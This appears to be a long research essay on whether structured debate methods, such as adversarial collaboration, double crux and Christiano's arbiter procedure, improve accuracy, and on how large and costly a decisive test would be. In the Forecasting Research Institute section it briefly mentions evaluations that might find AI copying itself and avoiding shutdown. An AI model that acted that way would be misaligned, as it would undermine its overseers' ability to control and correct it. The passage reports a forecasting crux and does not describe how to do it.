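Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked participants whether their beliefs had changed. They contacted 87 people from 18 collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of them replied. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

That makes about ten people who clearly changed their minds. If nobody who ignored the survey changed their mind, the true share among the 87 is 11%, and if all of them did, it is 78%. The survey also missed the collaborations that went worst, because nobody from an unfinished project replied.

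The individual answers are more informative than the percentages. One person said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Another discovered that a choice their team made in analysing data had partly caused the conflict with the existing model. A member of a team whose model had done well thought the other side should have changed its view but was "slow to come around".

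One scholar said they had learned from the studies when a collaborator's intuition holds and when their own does. Christiano wants Alice and Bob to learn something similar when they revise how much to respect each other's opinion on a certain type of question. The scholar's remark is one person's impression, but they had seen both intuitions tested against data.

Most participants found adversarial collaboration harder than ordinary research, largely because the two sides had to agree on methods in advance. They reported few serious conflicts and generally rated the resulting papers above their other work.

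### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had left experts and superforecasters far apart on the dangers of AI. In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together two groups of 11 people to find out why. According to its paper, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. The "concerned" group were all experts, whom the Institute found through staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and through the wider effective altruism community.

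For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
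| AI better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the groups' forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecasts. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project. The Institute had no comparison group that made forecasts for eight weeks without arguing, so we can't tell how much the forecasts would have changed anyway.

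We also cannot tell whether the change was an improvement. Moving from 25% to 20% improves a Brier score from 0.06 to 0.04 if there is no catastrophe by 2100, but worsens it from 0.56 to 0.64 if there is one.

#### Weak cruxes

The Institute asked participants to look for cruxes that would resolve fairly soon, usually by 2030, and would change their views of the long-term risk as much as possible. It calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would close the gap between the median pair of participants by an average of 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or about 5%. If each crux closed 5% of the remaining gap, it would take 14 cruxes to halve the gap. It would probably take more, since the Institute thinks the answers are related, so each one would add less new information.

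One strong crux was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would shift their views, although theoretical arguments had not. The concerned group would worry less if several more years of progress passed without such a demonstration.

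Few other questions mattered so much to both sides. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. In many cases, resolving one side's uncertainty would not have changed the other side's view.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have found out something new, but a group whose members all wait for one another will respond slowly to any argument.

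#### What they learned about the disagreement

The participants worked out fairly precisely where they differed. Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100, and both thought severe harm over the next thousand years was a serious possibility. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well. They made real progress towards a shared causal model, which is Sabien's goal for double crux, though their forecasts hardly converged.

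People may be able to identify many of the same disagreements with less work. *Why They Disagree* (2025) uses an algorithm to extract the arguments about AI from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that the two sides differ over causes and predictions more than over morals. By its account, the Institute found the same, but its project took months of structured work and produced little convergence. The comparison is loose, because the podcast guests were different people and the analysis also covered jobs and relationships. Still, if an outsider can learn what divides two camps by analysing their public statements, the disputants need to gain something more from eight weeks of meetings.

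The two groups also differed over how to reason. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. One reader of the Institute's summary sided with the sceptics, writing that an argument is very unlikely to be strong enough to trust if it fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their record of good forecasts. He also thought the concerned group had more to lose by changing their minds, because their view made their work extremely important. Another reader noted that anyone who expects a break with history has to argue for it at length, whereas someone who expects more of the same need only point to the past.

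On the early questions from the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, which weakens the first reader's argument. In 2030, most of the cruxes will have answers, and it will be clearer which group forecasts AI better over several years. The Institute leaves open how much that should affect anyone's trust in a forecast for 2100. A later version of the study is titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

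### Are shared cruxes common?

CFAR's instructors report much better results with double crux, in which two people look for another statement that would change either one's mind. In an online debate in 2017, Sabien said that CFAR had taught the technique to several hundred people at workshops, or well over a thousand counting short classes. CFAR had kept this class while dropping others that didn't prove useful. He said that far more people had found it useful than had struggled with it, and that many were surprised by how often they found a shared crux.

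One instructor described an argument about open borders in which one person turned out to believe that opening them would hardly change the number of immigrants. The two looked up some statistics, made a rough calculation, and resolved the disagreement. The instructor had seen double crux settle disputes completely, but mostly between members of CFAR's staff. He wasn't convinced that it was the best method and more often used one that didn't require the other person's cooperation.

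Gregory Lewis, a critic who had worked in public health, thought shared cruxes should be rare, because most people's views on a complicated question rest on many considerations, none of them decisive. An atheist who comes to doubt the argument from evil usually has other reasons not to believe in God. Even if he has a crux, the believer he is talking to may have a different one.

Another participant in the debate roughly estimated how often two people would share a crux. If people have a crux for a third of their beliefs, two people will both have one about a tenth of the time, and he guessed that they would share the same one no more than 5% of the time. According to CFAR's own data, however, about half of its participants found a double crux. The difference matters because Sabien said he would value the technique highly if people could find a shared crux in 40% to 70% of disagreements,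 and would lean towards giving up on it if the figure was 10% to 25%.

The two figures may come from different kinds of disputes. The instructor who told the open borders story thought double crux worked best for quick disagreements about what to do, between people with similar goals, and a workshop can supply plenty of those. The AI project is a better guide to long-standing disputes between well-informed people, and its careful search found mostly separate and weak cruxes. This supports Lewis's view in the disputes where Christiano's procedure is most needed.

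#### What counts as a crux

The two sides may also have been counting different things. *A taxonomy of cruxes* describes "conjunctive" cruxes, in which several considerations together would change someone's mind, though none would alone. If these count, nearly everyone has a crux for nearly everything. But a crux made up of six considerations leaves the disputants with six things to discuss, which removes much of the advantage of looking for a crux.

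The instructor gave a better reason to expect single cruxes. He has many grounds for believing that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. If he learned he was on the moon, those grounds would all become irrelevant at once. He thinks many stubborn disputes work like this, with two people disagreeing about which evidence matters because of some background assumption that neither has mentioned.

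Lewis suggested a way to test cruxes without knowing the truth. He argued that if giving up a crux would make you give up a belief, you can't consistently think the belief more probable than the crux. Suppose someone says the crux of their opposition to a tax rise is that it would cause a recession. If they are 90% sure the tax rise would be bad but only 60% sure it would cause a recession, they must have other reasons for opposing it. Lewis offered to bet, at odds of 5 to 1 against himself, that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by trained people would break this rule.

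The rule is too strict, because people can change their minds about B without ruling it out. In general,

P(B) = P(C) × P(B if C is true) + (1 − P(C)) × P(B if C is false).

Lewis assumes that the probability of B would be zero if C were false. If giving up C only has to lower someone's confidence in B to 50%, then P(B) can be as high as (1 + P(C))/2, which is 80% when P(C) is 60%. The tax example breaks this looser rule too, but somebody who was 75% sure that the tax rise would be bad would break only Lewis's version. With that correction, CFAR could run the test in an afternoon by asking people for two probabilities. The test would show whether people are finding real cruxes, but not whether finding them helps.

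Lewis suspected that double crux might do harm by teaching people to give one consideration too much weight. Sabien agreed that careful reasoners would have fewer single cruxes than other people. Lewis preferred how good philosophers he knew handled disagreements. Each person offers the considerations that most affect their view. They discuss these in order of how much each could change their minds, and move on when a topic stops being productive. Sabien thought this was about 85% the same as double crux, while Lewis put the overlap at 25%.

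### Evidence from insiders

Lewis did not doubt that CFAR's instructors and participants were sincere. He compared their reports to those of chiropractors, who see patients get better and believe the treatment worked. Many forms of alternative medicine have thousands of satisfied customers but do no better than a placebo in proper trials. CFAR's participants had often spent thousands of dollars and several enjoyable days among like-minded people, so they might have praised double crux whether or not it worked. He recalled that an earlier CFAR evaluation had found large improvements in self-reports and smaller ones on objective measures.

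*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* cites a 2015 survey of 135 participants as evidence that the workshops help. The survey compared their answers before and after a workshop and found significant changes in many areas. But it covered well-being, personality, behaviour and productivity, and people can improve in all of these without becoming more accurate about the questions they argue over.

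CFAR ran one informal comparison. At a workshop, two instructors taught double crux to half of the group, while Sabien discussed with the other half how such conversations go wrong. He reported that the first half did "noticeably better" when they later tried to resolve disagreements, but gave no figures. He also noted that only the first half had learned to turn a disagreement into concrete observations or predictions, so this advice alone might explain the difference. The comparison is still more useful than testimonials, because both halves had come to the same workshop and presumably enjoyed it about equally.

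#### "You have to be taught it in person"

Sabien's main reply was that the critics were wrong to judge double crux by its written version. He had published that version for people who couldn't come to a workshop, and had not expected it to be very good. He said most of the strongest critics had never practised with a skilled partner. He had offered to do a public double crux with a sceptic, but no one had accepted.

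*Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* reports that people seem to learn double crux by word of mouth and that it hasn't spread much beyond CFAR's circle. The post lists dozens of skills the technique may require, from noticing that you have become defensive to turning vague beliefs into predictions. One commenter said he had learned more about double crux from watching a live session than from anything he had read.

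That session was between Sarah Constantin and John Salvatier, who disagreed about the value of the intellectual side of their community. In *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (2017), she described it as a collaborative search for the exact point where they disagreed, which she thought was much better than a debate. Lewis read her account and couldn't find a double crux in it. Most of the discussion seemed to be about whether Salvatier's own project was making progress, and it wasn't clear that an answer would have changed either person's mind about the community.

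Another spectator noticed that Constantin and Salvatier were answering each other's doubts, and could have changed each other's minds without reaching the points that mattered to her. This would concern an arbiter. If Judy had been in the audience, she might have watched the two agree and still not have known what to believe.

Double crux may really require personal teaching, as many skills do, but this requirement also gives CFAR a way to explain any failure. Someone who gets nowhere with double crux may not have learned it properly. Sabien himself acknowledged this danger. The method also requires a long list of other skills, and Lewis pointed out that two people who are curious, calm and willing to change their minds might settle their dispute just as well without looking for a crux.

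Even reported failures are open to interpretation. A commenter on *Musings on Double Crux* had twice tried to discuss a practical question and ended up debating how to add together different people's welfare, although he and his partner were both utilitarians. He considered this a failure, but others replied that it was a success because the two had found out what they really disagreed about. If the practical question had a known answer, the commenters could have checked whether either person had moved closer to it.

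### Who reports back, and compared with what

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who chose to give it. Suppose 100 pairs try a technique and 20 settle their dispute. If three-quarters of the successful pairs and a tenth of the others talk about it afterwards, we will hear about 15 successes and 8 failures. The technique will seem to work about two-thirds of the time, when it works a fifth of the time. The choice of disputes can also make a technique look better than it is. *Musings on Double Crux* reports that people who met to practise often had trouble finding anything to disagree about, or dropped their opinions as soon as they started talking. Disputes like that are easy to resolve by any method.

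The reports also depend on people's judgments of their own conversations and work. Scholars who have spent years on a joint study have a motive to think it was worthwhile. Participants can reliably judge whether a conversation was pleasant, and probably whether they understood the other side. But they are poorly placed to judge whether they ended up closer to the truth, because a person who has been talked into a mistake will also think they have learned something.

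Case reports also lack a comparison group, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the procedure. Some disputes end because one person looks up a fact, which they might have done anyway. Two people who spend a couple of hours on double crux might have gained as much by reading instead, as Lewis suggested.

Most of these biases make a procedure look better than it is, so disappointing reports from people who hoped for success deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to find cruxes that would narrow the disagreement much further. It chose its participants before it knew how the discussions would go, and it published the result. But it chose them because they disagreed strongly, and the question was about the rest of the century. An instructor who sees two colleagues settle an argument about immigration in an afternoon is watching a much easier kind of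 dispute, so both reports could be right.

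## Why a decisive test would be large

A few assumptions are enough for a rough estimate of the sample sizes and costs of Christiano's "massive scientific project". These estimates are illustrations, since some of the assumptions are guesses and changing one can multiply the result by ten or more.

### Small effects

Suppose researchers want to repeat the Buenos Aires comparison, in which groups that broke a question into parts beat groups that pooled their guesses by 0.26 standard deviations. They randomly assign *n* groups to each method, and each group answers one question. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*), which is the typical amount by which chance alone shifts it.

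Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Guidelines from Wharton (2021) point out that this makes them four times as willing to miss a real effect as to report a false one. To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.960 standard errors from zero. Observed differences vary around the true one, so for 80% of them to pass, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors away, or 2.802 in total. That gives

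0.26 = 2.802 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × (2.802/0.26)² = 232.3.

Rounding up, each arm needs 233 groups. With four people in a group, the experiment needs 1,864 people.

Each group can answer several questions, though its answers won't be independent. If a group's errors on different questions have a correlation of *r*, then *m* answers provide as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, four answers provide as much information as 4/1.3, or about 3.1, independent ones. Each arm then needs 76 groups, for a total of 608 people. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. If it were 0.5, each arm would need 146 groups.

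If the true effect is 0.26 and the correlation is 0.1, an experiment with the original 30 groups in each arm will detect it only about 42% of the time. The true effect may also be smaller, because statistically significant results from small experiments usually overestimate the effect. If it is half as large, the number of groups needed quadruples, to about 302 in each arm.

Participants in Buenos Aires spent about half an hour on the questions, so an experiment with 608 people would take about 300 hours of their time. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues paid people through a prize draw worth about $6 an hour on average, and at that rate the payments would total about $1,800. The cost is low because people can discuss a question like the number of steps in an obelisk in five minutes, and the answer is already known.

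### Noisy outcomes

Forecasts are much harder to test, because whether an event happens reveals little about how good the forecast was. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The midpoint of Alice's and Bob's forecasts is 60%, and the procedure moves them both to 70%, which is exactly right. If the event happens, their Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.09, a gain of 0.07. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.36 to 0.49, a loss of 0.13. The expected gain is

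0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

The two possible results are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.092, about nine times the expected gain. Over *N* independent questions, the standard error of the average gain is 0.092/√*N*. For 80% power, the gain has to be 2.802 times as large as this, so

*N* = (2.802 × 0.0917/0.01)² ≈ 660.

MacKay (2025) explains the same problem in *Who has the best probabilities?*, using the football forecasting tournaments his mathematics department holds at the University of York. A forecaster whose probabilities are always off by 0.1 scores only 0.01 worse, on average, than one who knows the true probabilities. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster still has about a 16% chance of being ahead. After 400, the chance is about 2%, but the better forecaster's lead will be statistically significant only about half the time.

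MacKay won the 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament, which covered 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002. The runner-up was his head of department, who submitted probabilities based on bookmakers' odds. MacKay thinks a convincing win would require a margin of more than 0.02, and that he was probably lucky.

Few studies have had 660 questions with known outcomes. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), which tested whether computer predictions help human forecasters, had 398. The Good Judgment Project's analysis of its first two years covered 199, and at that rate the project would have needed almost seven years to reach 660.

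If each dispute takes eight hours from each of the two disputants and two hours from the arbiter, it takes 18 hours in total. The 660 disputes in one arm would then take 11,880 hours, or about six people working full-time for a year. A second arm, in which people spend the same time on the same questions without the procedure, would double that. The arms need to share questions because otherwise one could do better simply by getting events that were easier to predict or turned out luckily. With different questions, each arm would need about 3,300, even if every event had the same 70% chance of happening.

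Eight hours is not much time for a difficult dispute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, the median sceptic spent 80. The calculation also assumes that the procedure always moves people to exactly the right probability. Other assumptions give very different results:

| What the procedure does (illustrations) | Independent questions | Hours for one arm |
|---|---|---|
| Moves every forecast from 50% to a correct 70% | 165 | 3,000 |
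| Moves every forecast from 60% to a correct 70% | 660 | 12,000 |
| Moves every forecast from 65% to a correct 70% | 2,640 | 47,000 |
| Moves 90% of forecasts from 60% to a correct 70%, and the rest down to 50% | 1,860 | 34,000 |
| Moves 80% of forecasts from 60% to a correct 70%, and the rest down to 50% | 17,000 | 306,000 |
| Moves every forecast from 2% to a correct 1% | 3,110 | 56,000 |

The occasional mistakes matter so much because moving from 60% to 50% when the right answer is 70% worsens the expected score by 0.03, three times the improvement from moving to 70%. If the procedure made this mistake a quarter of the time, it would have no expected benefit. The last row is relevant to forecasts of disasters, since only about 31 of the events would happen even with 3,110 questions.

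These figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same period rarely are. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the result of the 2024 US presidential election affected the answers to many questions about 2025. If questions came in sets of ten and the gains within each set had a correlation of 0.2, the test would need 2.8 times as many questions, or about 1,850 instead of 660.

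When questions are correlated, overconfident forecasters can also score well by luck. A forecaster who treats one election result as certain, and bases every other forecast on it, will do very well or very badly depending on who wins. A procedure that made pairs too sure of a shared assumption could look excellent if that assumption happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, which would make a live test take even longer.

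### Which parts work, and for whom

If the full procedure beats the midpoint, researchers will want to know which ingredients helped, whether they help experts as much as beginners, and whether the results depend on the subject or the arbiter. Four sets of rules, three subject areas, two levels of expertise and two kinds of arbiter make 48 combinations. Testing each on its own 660 disputes would take about 570,000 hours.

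Researchers can avoid much of this if they only want averages. To find out whether an arbiter helps overall, for example, they can combine the disputes from every subject and both levels of expertise. But that average can't show whether arbiters help experts more than beginners. Statisticians call this kind of difference an interaction, and measuring it takes many more disputes than measuring an average.

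Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why it takes a large study to test whether a procedure helps experts more than beginners. Suppose half of *N* people use the procedure and half don't, and individual results have a standard deviation of *σ*. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2*σ*/√*N*. To compare the benefit for experts and beginners, the researcher must calculate it separately for each group and subtract one from the other. This involves four averages, each based on a quarter of the people, so the standard error doubles to 4*σ*/√*N*.

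The interaction is also likely to be smaller than the average benefit. If experts gain 25 points and beginners gain 15, the average benefit is 20 but the difference is 10. Detecting an effect half as large with twice the standard error takes 4² = 16 times the sample. The estimation experiment would grow from 608 people to 9,728, and the forecasting test would need 10,560 questions and about 190,000 hours for one arm.

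The factor of 16 depends on the size of the interaction. If experts gained 30 points and beginners 10, the difference would equal the average gain, and the sample would need to be only four times as large. If experts gained 40 and beginners nothing, the sample wouldn't need to be any larger. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* also says that the expected size of an interaction depends on its shape, and that interactions are often modest. In an example in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the total sample rises from 664 to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks from 0.6 standard deviations to 0.15.

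An experiment sized to detect only the average benefit will probably give misleading results about interactions. If it has 80% power to detect the average benefit, it has only about 10% power to detect an interaction half that size. When it does find a significant interaction, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true size.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a common mistake that hides the problem. Researchers find a significant effect in one group and no significant effect in another, and conclude that the groups differ. For example, the benefit might be significant for experts and just miss significance for beginners, even though the two estimates are almost the same.

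More arms also raise the chance of a false positive. Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons, and if none of the rules makes any difference, the chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level is about one in five. Dividing the 5% threshold by six solves this but requires about 54% more participants. Choosing the most important comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory requires fewer participants.

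The experiment needs enough arbiters as well as enough disputes. If one arbiter rules on all 660 disputes, the result may reflect that arbiter more than arbiters in general. Suppose the benefit varies between arbiters with a standard deviation of 0.009, nearly as large as the average gain of 0.01. Five arbiters could not provide 80% power, however many disputes they judged. Twenty could, but each would have to judge 49 disputes, for a total of 980.

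### Benefits that take months

Christiano expects most of the benefit to come from improved intuitions, and he doesn't expect them to improve quickly. In *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, he says that when Alice and Bob start again, they may repeat almost the same disagreements, though much faster, until at some point the discussion goes differently. An experiment that stops after one or two passes could therefore find no benefit even if he is right.

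To measure this kind of learning, researchers would have to follow the same people through many disputes and test them on new questions along the way. If one arm had 100 pairs who each worked through 20 disputes, the pairs and their arbiters would spend a total of 36,000 hours, including 160 hours for each disputant. A control group would have to spend just as long on the same subjects, since people who spend 160 hours thinking about economics will probably get better at it whatever rules they follow.

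Many participants would drop out. If 5% of those remaining left during each dispute, only about 36 out of 100 people would finish all 20, and about 13 out of 100 pairs would still have both members. The people who stayed would probably be those who enjoyed the procedure or did well at it. Comparing only the finishers could make a useless procedure look good, so the researchers would have to pay people to take the final test even if they had quit the disputes.

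The effect on new questions could also be tiny. In the third Buenos Aires study, people who had worked in groups improved more on questions nobody had discussed than people who had worked alone did, but the difference was only 0.05 standard deviations and wasn't significant. Detecting a difference that small would take about 6,300 independent participants in each arm. But people in the study practiced for only twenty minutes, so the result is a poor guide to what 160 hours of practice might do.

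Participants also learn from the news. If Alice hears how last month's disputed forecasts turned out, she may improve because of that feedback rather than Judy's rulings. The researchers could use questions whose outcomes stay unknown until the end of the study, but they would have to wait longer for their results.

### Training, adherence and blinding

Researchers have to teach the procedure before they can test it. CFAR's instructors say that people need to learn double crux in person, and Christiano's procedure has more steps. If each disputant needed 20 hours of training and each of the 660 pairs had only one dispute, training would take 26,400 hours, more than twice as long as the disputes themselves. Using 66 pairs with ten disputes each would cut training to 2,640 hours, but disputes involving the same pair are not independent, so the test would need more than 660 disputes.

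People who have learned a procedure don't always follow it. In the second Buenos Aires study, groups that watched the video on decomposition scored, on average, about 1.06 standard deviations higher on the raters' scale for decomposition than groups that watched the video on pooling guesses. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 14% of the groups taught to pool guesses used more decomposition than the average group taught to decompose. Alice and Bob would have eight hours in which they could drift back to their normal way of arguing.

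If 30% of the groups ignored their instructions and gained nothing, an effect of 0.26 would shrink to 0.18, and the estimation experiment would need 474 groups in each arm instead of 233. One commenter on Gelman's post thought even a factor of 16 was too optimistic for interactions, because experimenters rarely check how closely participants followed instructions. Excluding the groups that ignored the rules could bias the comparison, since groups that follow a demanding procedure may be calmer or more capable to begin with.

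The disputants cannot be blinded, that is, kept from knowing which treatment they have received. A patient can take a pill without knowing whether it contains a drug, but Alice knows whether she is listing subquestions and Judy knows whether she is ruling on them. If they have high hopes for the procedure, they may try harder.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes reduces bias, because the disputants' enthusiasm for a procedure can't change whether an event happened. Researchers can also avoid telling the people who write and resolve the questions which group each disputant is in. But enthusiasm could still make disputants try harder. To equalize effort, the researchers would need to give the control group a rival procedure that seems just as promising and teach it equally well, which would make the control group about as expensive to run as the treatment group.

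### Answers that arrive late or never

Money can buy hours and participants, but the answers to the questions people most want to settle may not exist yet. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because researchers can score short-term questions soon, but the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve.

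About three years after its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had answers to only 38 questions. A test with 38 independent questions would have about a 10% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.01 in Brier score.

Even a question with a deadline may depend on someone's opinion. One of the tournament's questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Policy questions can be harder to settle. Economists can observe employment after a tariff, but not what it would have been without the tariff, so the "known answer" is an estimate that Alice and Bob may dispute.

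Karger and colleagues propose a faster way to score forecasts, called reciprocal scoring. Researchers randomly divide forecasters with good records into teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. Participants can find out within days how well they predicted the other team's view of a pandemic 25 years away. Karger and colleagues say these scores are highly correlated with accuracy on short-term questions.

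Testing a dispute procedure with reciprocal scoring has the same weakness as scoring Alice and Bob against Judy. If both teams share a mistake, as the tournament's experts and superforecasters did about AI progress, a pair that corrects it will score worse than a pair that adopts it. Karger and colleagues accept that these scores are imperfect and want researchers to check them against real outcomes where possible, but researchers can't do this for long-range questions.

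They also suggest looking for early signs of a distant outcome. In 2015, for example, experts chose three developments that might show whether AI was on course to disrupt office work by about 2040. The experts looked for signs closely related to the outcome but not to one another. Researchers could score forecasts of such signs within a few years, but someone still has to judge how closely the signs are related to the outcome, and that may be what Alice and Bob disagree about.

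The quickest solution is to use questions that already have answers, but these tend to be the wrong kind. More than half of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a collection for testing AI forecasters, concern security and defence, and nearly all of those come from one database of armed conflicts. Writing questions from old news stories introduces a different bias, because the stories suggest questions nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. A test with 10,000 such questions could measure the benefit very precisely and still provide little evidence about whether the procedures help with disputes over takeoff speeds.

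### What AI can make cheaper

Using AI disputants would remove most of the 12,000 hours. Researchers could run the same dispute under all 48 combinations of rules, subjects, expertise and arbiters, at least with models that imitate different levels of expertise. Boredom and dropouts wouldn't be a problem. Researchers could also run each version many times to average out the randomness in the models' answers.

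But repeating a debate doesn't produce more outcomes. If a pair of models debates one election 1,000 times, the election still has only one result. In the example where forecasts move from 60% to a correct 70%, the noise comes entirely from whether the events happen, so the researchers would still need 660 independent questions. To find out whether the benefit differs between economics and military affairs, they might need thousands.

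Researchers can avoid waiting by giving the models questions about the past, provided the models don't already know what happened, which is hard to ensure. Paleka and colleagues found that searching for "wuhan" in a search engine limited to articles from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, probably because the ranking reflected later interest in the institute. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If researchers in 2025 ask whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, a model that knows the date of the test can work out that the answer must be no if the question has already been settled, because she wouldn't have turned 100 until 2026.

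A model can also remember the answer from its training data. Researchers usually check for this by comparing its accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorized an answer. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, which researchers usually take as a sign of leaked answers. A model's knowledge is less out of date for events soon after its cutoff, so it can do better on them without having seen the answers.

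Even faint memories of outcomes can distort a test. Suppose a model would give an event a 60% chance without any memory of the outcome, but a faint memory that it happened moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%. The squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, a reduction of three-quarters. Comparing two procedures with the same model may not remove this distortion, because a long discussion may bring out more of what the model remembers. If forecasts made without memory would have an average squared error of 0.21, and discussion increases the pull towards the truth from 10% of the way to 13%, the error falls by 0.011. That is more than the entire gain in the forecasting illustration, with no improvement in reasoning.

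Zhang and Stadie measure the leakage in two ways. One is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, since accuracy should decline gradually unless the model has memorized outcomes. The other is to compare the model with a similar one whose earlier cutoff means it can't have been trained on the answers. Both methods detected leakage in models deliberately trained on leaked answers. Neither found it around the cutoffs of five models that the usual check would have made look suspicious, so tests on past questions may still be useful. But a leak too small for these methods to detect could still be larger than the benefit of the procedure.

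AI can also help researchers run experiments with people. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), people using AI took a median of about 6 to 12 minutes to determine how a question had turned out. At that speed, 660 questions would take about 66 to 132 hours, or about 1% of the time the disputes would take. Automating the job completely would therefore save little more.

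AI is more useful for checking whether people follow the procedure. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had five language models rate how far each group had broken the question into parts, and each model's ratings correlated with the average human rating at more than 0.7. An AI facilitator could also explain the rules and remind Alice and Bob to choose their most significant disagreement. This would give every pair the same guidance without the cost of training human facilitators.

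Replacing Judy with an AI system would save two of the 18 hours in each dispute, or 1,320 of the 11,880 in total, and the researchers would then be testing a different arbiter. Alice and Bob would still need their eight hours each, and months of practice if Christiano is right about intuitions. AI disputants could finish their 660 disputes within days, but if the questions were about 2030, the researchers would still have to wait until then to score the answers. By then, developers would probably have replaced the models, and the researchers still wouldn't know whether people would benefit in the same way.

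## What would count as adequate evidence

Even a large trial can fail to show whether a procedure improves accuracy if it compares the procedure with the wrong alternative or uses the wrong measure of success. Researchers need to choose the alternative and the measure before they recruit anyone.

### Five ways to spend the same hours

The researchers first ask many people how likely something is and pair those whose answers are at least 30 percentage points apart. They should ask everyone twice, about a week apart, because people's answers vary from day to day. If two people's answers both average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, their answers on a given day will be at least 30 points apart about one time in six, even though they don't really disagree.

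The pairs then go at random into five arms. Each question goes to one pair in every arm, so no arm gets easier questions.

| Arm | What Alice and Bob do | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | Work alone and never hear from each other | The baseline for every other arm |
| Free discussion | Talk however they like | Against separate answers: what talking adds |
| Decomposition only | Break the question into subquestions, with nobody to appeal to | Against free discussion: what the structure adds |
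| Arbiter only | Argue about the whole question until Judy rules | Against free discussion: what a ruling adds |
| Both | Follow Christiano's steps, starting again as often as time allows | Against each single ingredient: what the other one adds to it |

The last arm also shows whether the components help more together than separately. For example, an arbiter may help only when the question is small enough for her to judge.

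Alice and Bob get the same number of hours in every arm, say eight each. Every dispute should also have a Judy, because otherwise only the arbiter arms would have a third person working for two hours. In the three arms without an arbiter, she studies the question alone and never speaks to Alice or Bob.

At the end, Alice and Bob each privately state a probability. The main score for every arm is the Brier score of the average of these two probabilities, so that no arm gains an advantage from averaging alone.

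Without the separate-answers arm, nobody could tell whether the full procedure makes pairs more accurate than working apart. Suppose free discussion scores 0.22, each single ingredient 0.21, and both together 0.19. The researchers would conclude that each ingredient helps. If the separate answers average 0.21, the full procedure did better than leaving the pairs apart. But if they average 0.17, every kind of conversation made the pairs less accurate, and the full procedure only did the least damage. The researchers could recommend the procedure in the first case but not in the second, even though the other four scores are the same. The average of the pairs' first answers can't replace this arm, because it leaves out what Alice and Bob would have learned from eight more hours on their own.

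### What to measure

The first measure is the disputants' accuracy. Judy's accuracy needs a separate score, because an institution may care only about her ruling. Her score in the arbiter arms can be compared with her score when she works alone in the other arms.

Many people who use the record of a dispute were not present for it, so an onlooker should also read the record and state a probability. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that would suit this measure. An AI model forecasts the result of a machine learning experiment from a description alone, the description plus an explanation written for that experiment, or the description plus an explanation borrowed from another experiment. In a dispute, one onlooker would read only the opening statements, a second would read the full record, and a third would read the opening statements with the record of a different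 dispute on the same subject. If the borrowed record helps as much as the real one, onlookers are learning general facts about the subject and little about the question in dispute.

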